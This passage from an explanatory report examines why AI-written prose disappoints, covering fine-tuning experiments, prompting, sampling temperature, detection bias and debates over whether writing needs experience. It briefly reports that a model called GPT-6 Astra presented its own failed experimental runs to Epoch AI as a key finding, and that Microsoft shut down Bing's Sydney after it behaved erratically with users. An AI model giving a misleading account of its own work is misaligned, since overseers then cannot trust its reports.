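An earlier version had scored even lower, at 9.9, and written worse. Its opinion piece about a company's new software took no position, and its piece about houseplants cited an invented study. It joined sentences with ", which" or ", so" 28 times as often as the original model. Kannike's instructions had recommended joining sentences this way, and training had led the model to overdo it. The earlier version followed the prompt only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for the original.

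Kannike then added checks on the training answers. For example, an opinion piece had to state a position early, and a personal reflection had to be in the first person. The model's success at following the prompt rose to 80%, but its score for bad habits also rose slightly, to 12.5, so a developer who looked only at that score would have released the earlier model, which was worse.

He still calls the voice flat, with runs of short declarative sentences, and says the model often invents people and places. No readers have judged the results in a blind test. Each version was about as good as the best answers it had imitated, so he plans to use good human writing as the next examples. Results from a model this small are also weak evidence of what the largest ones could learn.

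A new laboratory has responded to the same complaint on a larger scale by building a model especially for writing. Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026) found the model's prose less predictable but "not necessarily any better". This is one reviewer's opinion, though it fits Kannike's experience.

### What prompts and settings can do

Instructions can reduce some faults. A request for plain paragraphs nearly eliminated em dashes from Claude Opus 4.6's essays, and one line in a prompt made the "not X but Y" construction much rarer in other Claude models' writing. Larger improvements seem to take much more work.

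*Fabula* describes a Google DeepMind tool that has ordinary Gemini models plan a story before they write it. The plan for each scene sets out what the audience should learn and feel, what each character wants and what stands in the way. To avoid clichés, the model also lists well-known stories that it shouldn't copy. The most elaborate versions write several candidates at each stage, have a model list their strengths and weaknesses, and keep the best one. Mirowski and colleagues report that this produces clearly better stories by their own evaluations, but makes writers wait much longer.

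The researchers got this result without retraining the model, which somewhat supports the claim that prompts are at fault. But they built 26 versions of the planner, and each one sends the model many separate prompts, so an ordinary user couldn't get the same result by rewording a request.

A reader of Read's newsletter suggests changing the temperature instead. This setting controls how much randomness the program uses when it picks each word:

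new probability ∝ old probability^(1 ÷ temperature)

Suppose that after "The library should open on", a model gives "Sundays" a probability of 60%, "time" 30% and "spinach" 10%. At a temperature of 2, these become 47%, 33% and 19%. The text gets more varied, but the probability of the senseless word almost doubles, because a higher temperature makes unlikely words more probable whether they are fresh or wrong.

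Raising the sampling temperature can reverse some of the narrowing from preference training. In the earlier example, raters' taste for the familiar raised the share of letters that began "I am writing to ask" from 60% to 77%, and a temperature of 3 would bring it back to 60%. But the higher temperature would also weaken any preference for better answers that the model had learned from the same raters.

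### Good prose that nobody notices

People may be too pessimistic about machine prose because they recognise it mainly when it is bad. Suppose a council receives 100 machine-written letters, 60 of them bad and 40 good. The clerk recognises 54 of the bad letters as machine-written, but only 4 of the good ones. Of the letters the clerk knows are machine-written, 93% are bad, compared with 60% of all 100.

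The fine-tuning experiment suggests this can happen. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which readers liked better. People might not make the same mistakes as a detector, but Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon also cite a report in *The New Yorker* that accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing. They also cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and machines, and 54% preferred the machine's.

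Selection can also make machines look better than they are. Altman once published a story by an unreleased OpenAI model as evidence that it was good at creative writing, but one chosen story can't show how the model usually writes. People also post the chatbot answers that impress them and forget the rest. Human writing benefits even more, because editors reject most bad manuscripts before the public sees them. A reader who compares an ordinary chatbot essay with a published one is comparing a first draft with writing that editors have already selected.

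These problems weaken personal impressions much more than measurements. Friedman's impression that models sound more robotic could come partly from noticing more bad examples. But the studies that counted dense phrasing and repeated plots collected their texts by a fixed procedure that didn't depend on complaints, so selective noticing can't explain their results.

### Whether writing needs a thinker

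Better training would not answer every objection to models' writing. In an essay for *The New York Times Magazine* that Read quotes, Sam Kriss argues that models can't use the best techniques because they have never experienced the world. He gives the example of Virginia Woolf calling the sea off a Scottish island a "great plateful of blue water" in *To the Lighthouse*. Kriss thinks only someone who has looked at a wide view and sat down hungry to a full plate could see what they have in common. Models instead attach sensory words to abstractions, as in the story Altman published, where Thursday "tastes of almost-Friday".

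In reply, Read argues that training could explain such phrases just as well, because they impress people who read quickly. He adds that nobody had really tried to build a model that writes well at the time, so explanations based on what models can never do were untested.

The fine-tuning experiment doesn't settle the argument, because the models were given the content of each author's original passage. Kriss could say that they borrowed the author's experience and supplied only the wording. In a fairer test, models would write a scene without being given its content, and readers who didn't know which was which would compare its images with those of good human writers. Models have been trained on millions of descriptions of hunger and of the sea, and people who have never seen a Scottish island can still enjoy Woolf's image. Second-hand knowledge might therefore be enough to produce a good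 image, though this is a guess.

People who hold that words don't count as writing unless someone meant them would reject any such test, whatever the result, because their objection isn't about the quality of the text. That objection may still be a good reason to prefer a human author.

Lambert partly agrees that a writer needs something to say, but he thinks training can provide it. He wants developers to give models strong personalities and clear opinions. He thinks Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, was the best writer relative to its general ability and had thoughts it wanted to share. Microsoft soon shut that version down because it behaved erratically with users, so the qualities that might improve a model's prose can also make it hard to sell.

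A report requires the more ordinary abilities of knowing the subject and judging what the reader needs. Models can acquire the knowledge. GPT-6 Astra ran its own experiment, then presented its failed runs to Epoch AI as a key finding. It had material to report but misjudged which part mattered. An expert can check such judgements, and developers could reward a model for getting them right. Kriss's objection is therefore much stronger for novels and personal essays, where readers want to know what the world was like for someone else.
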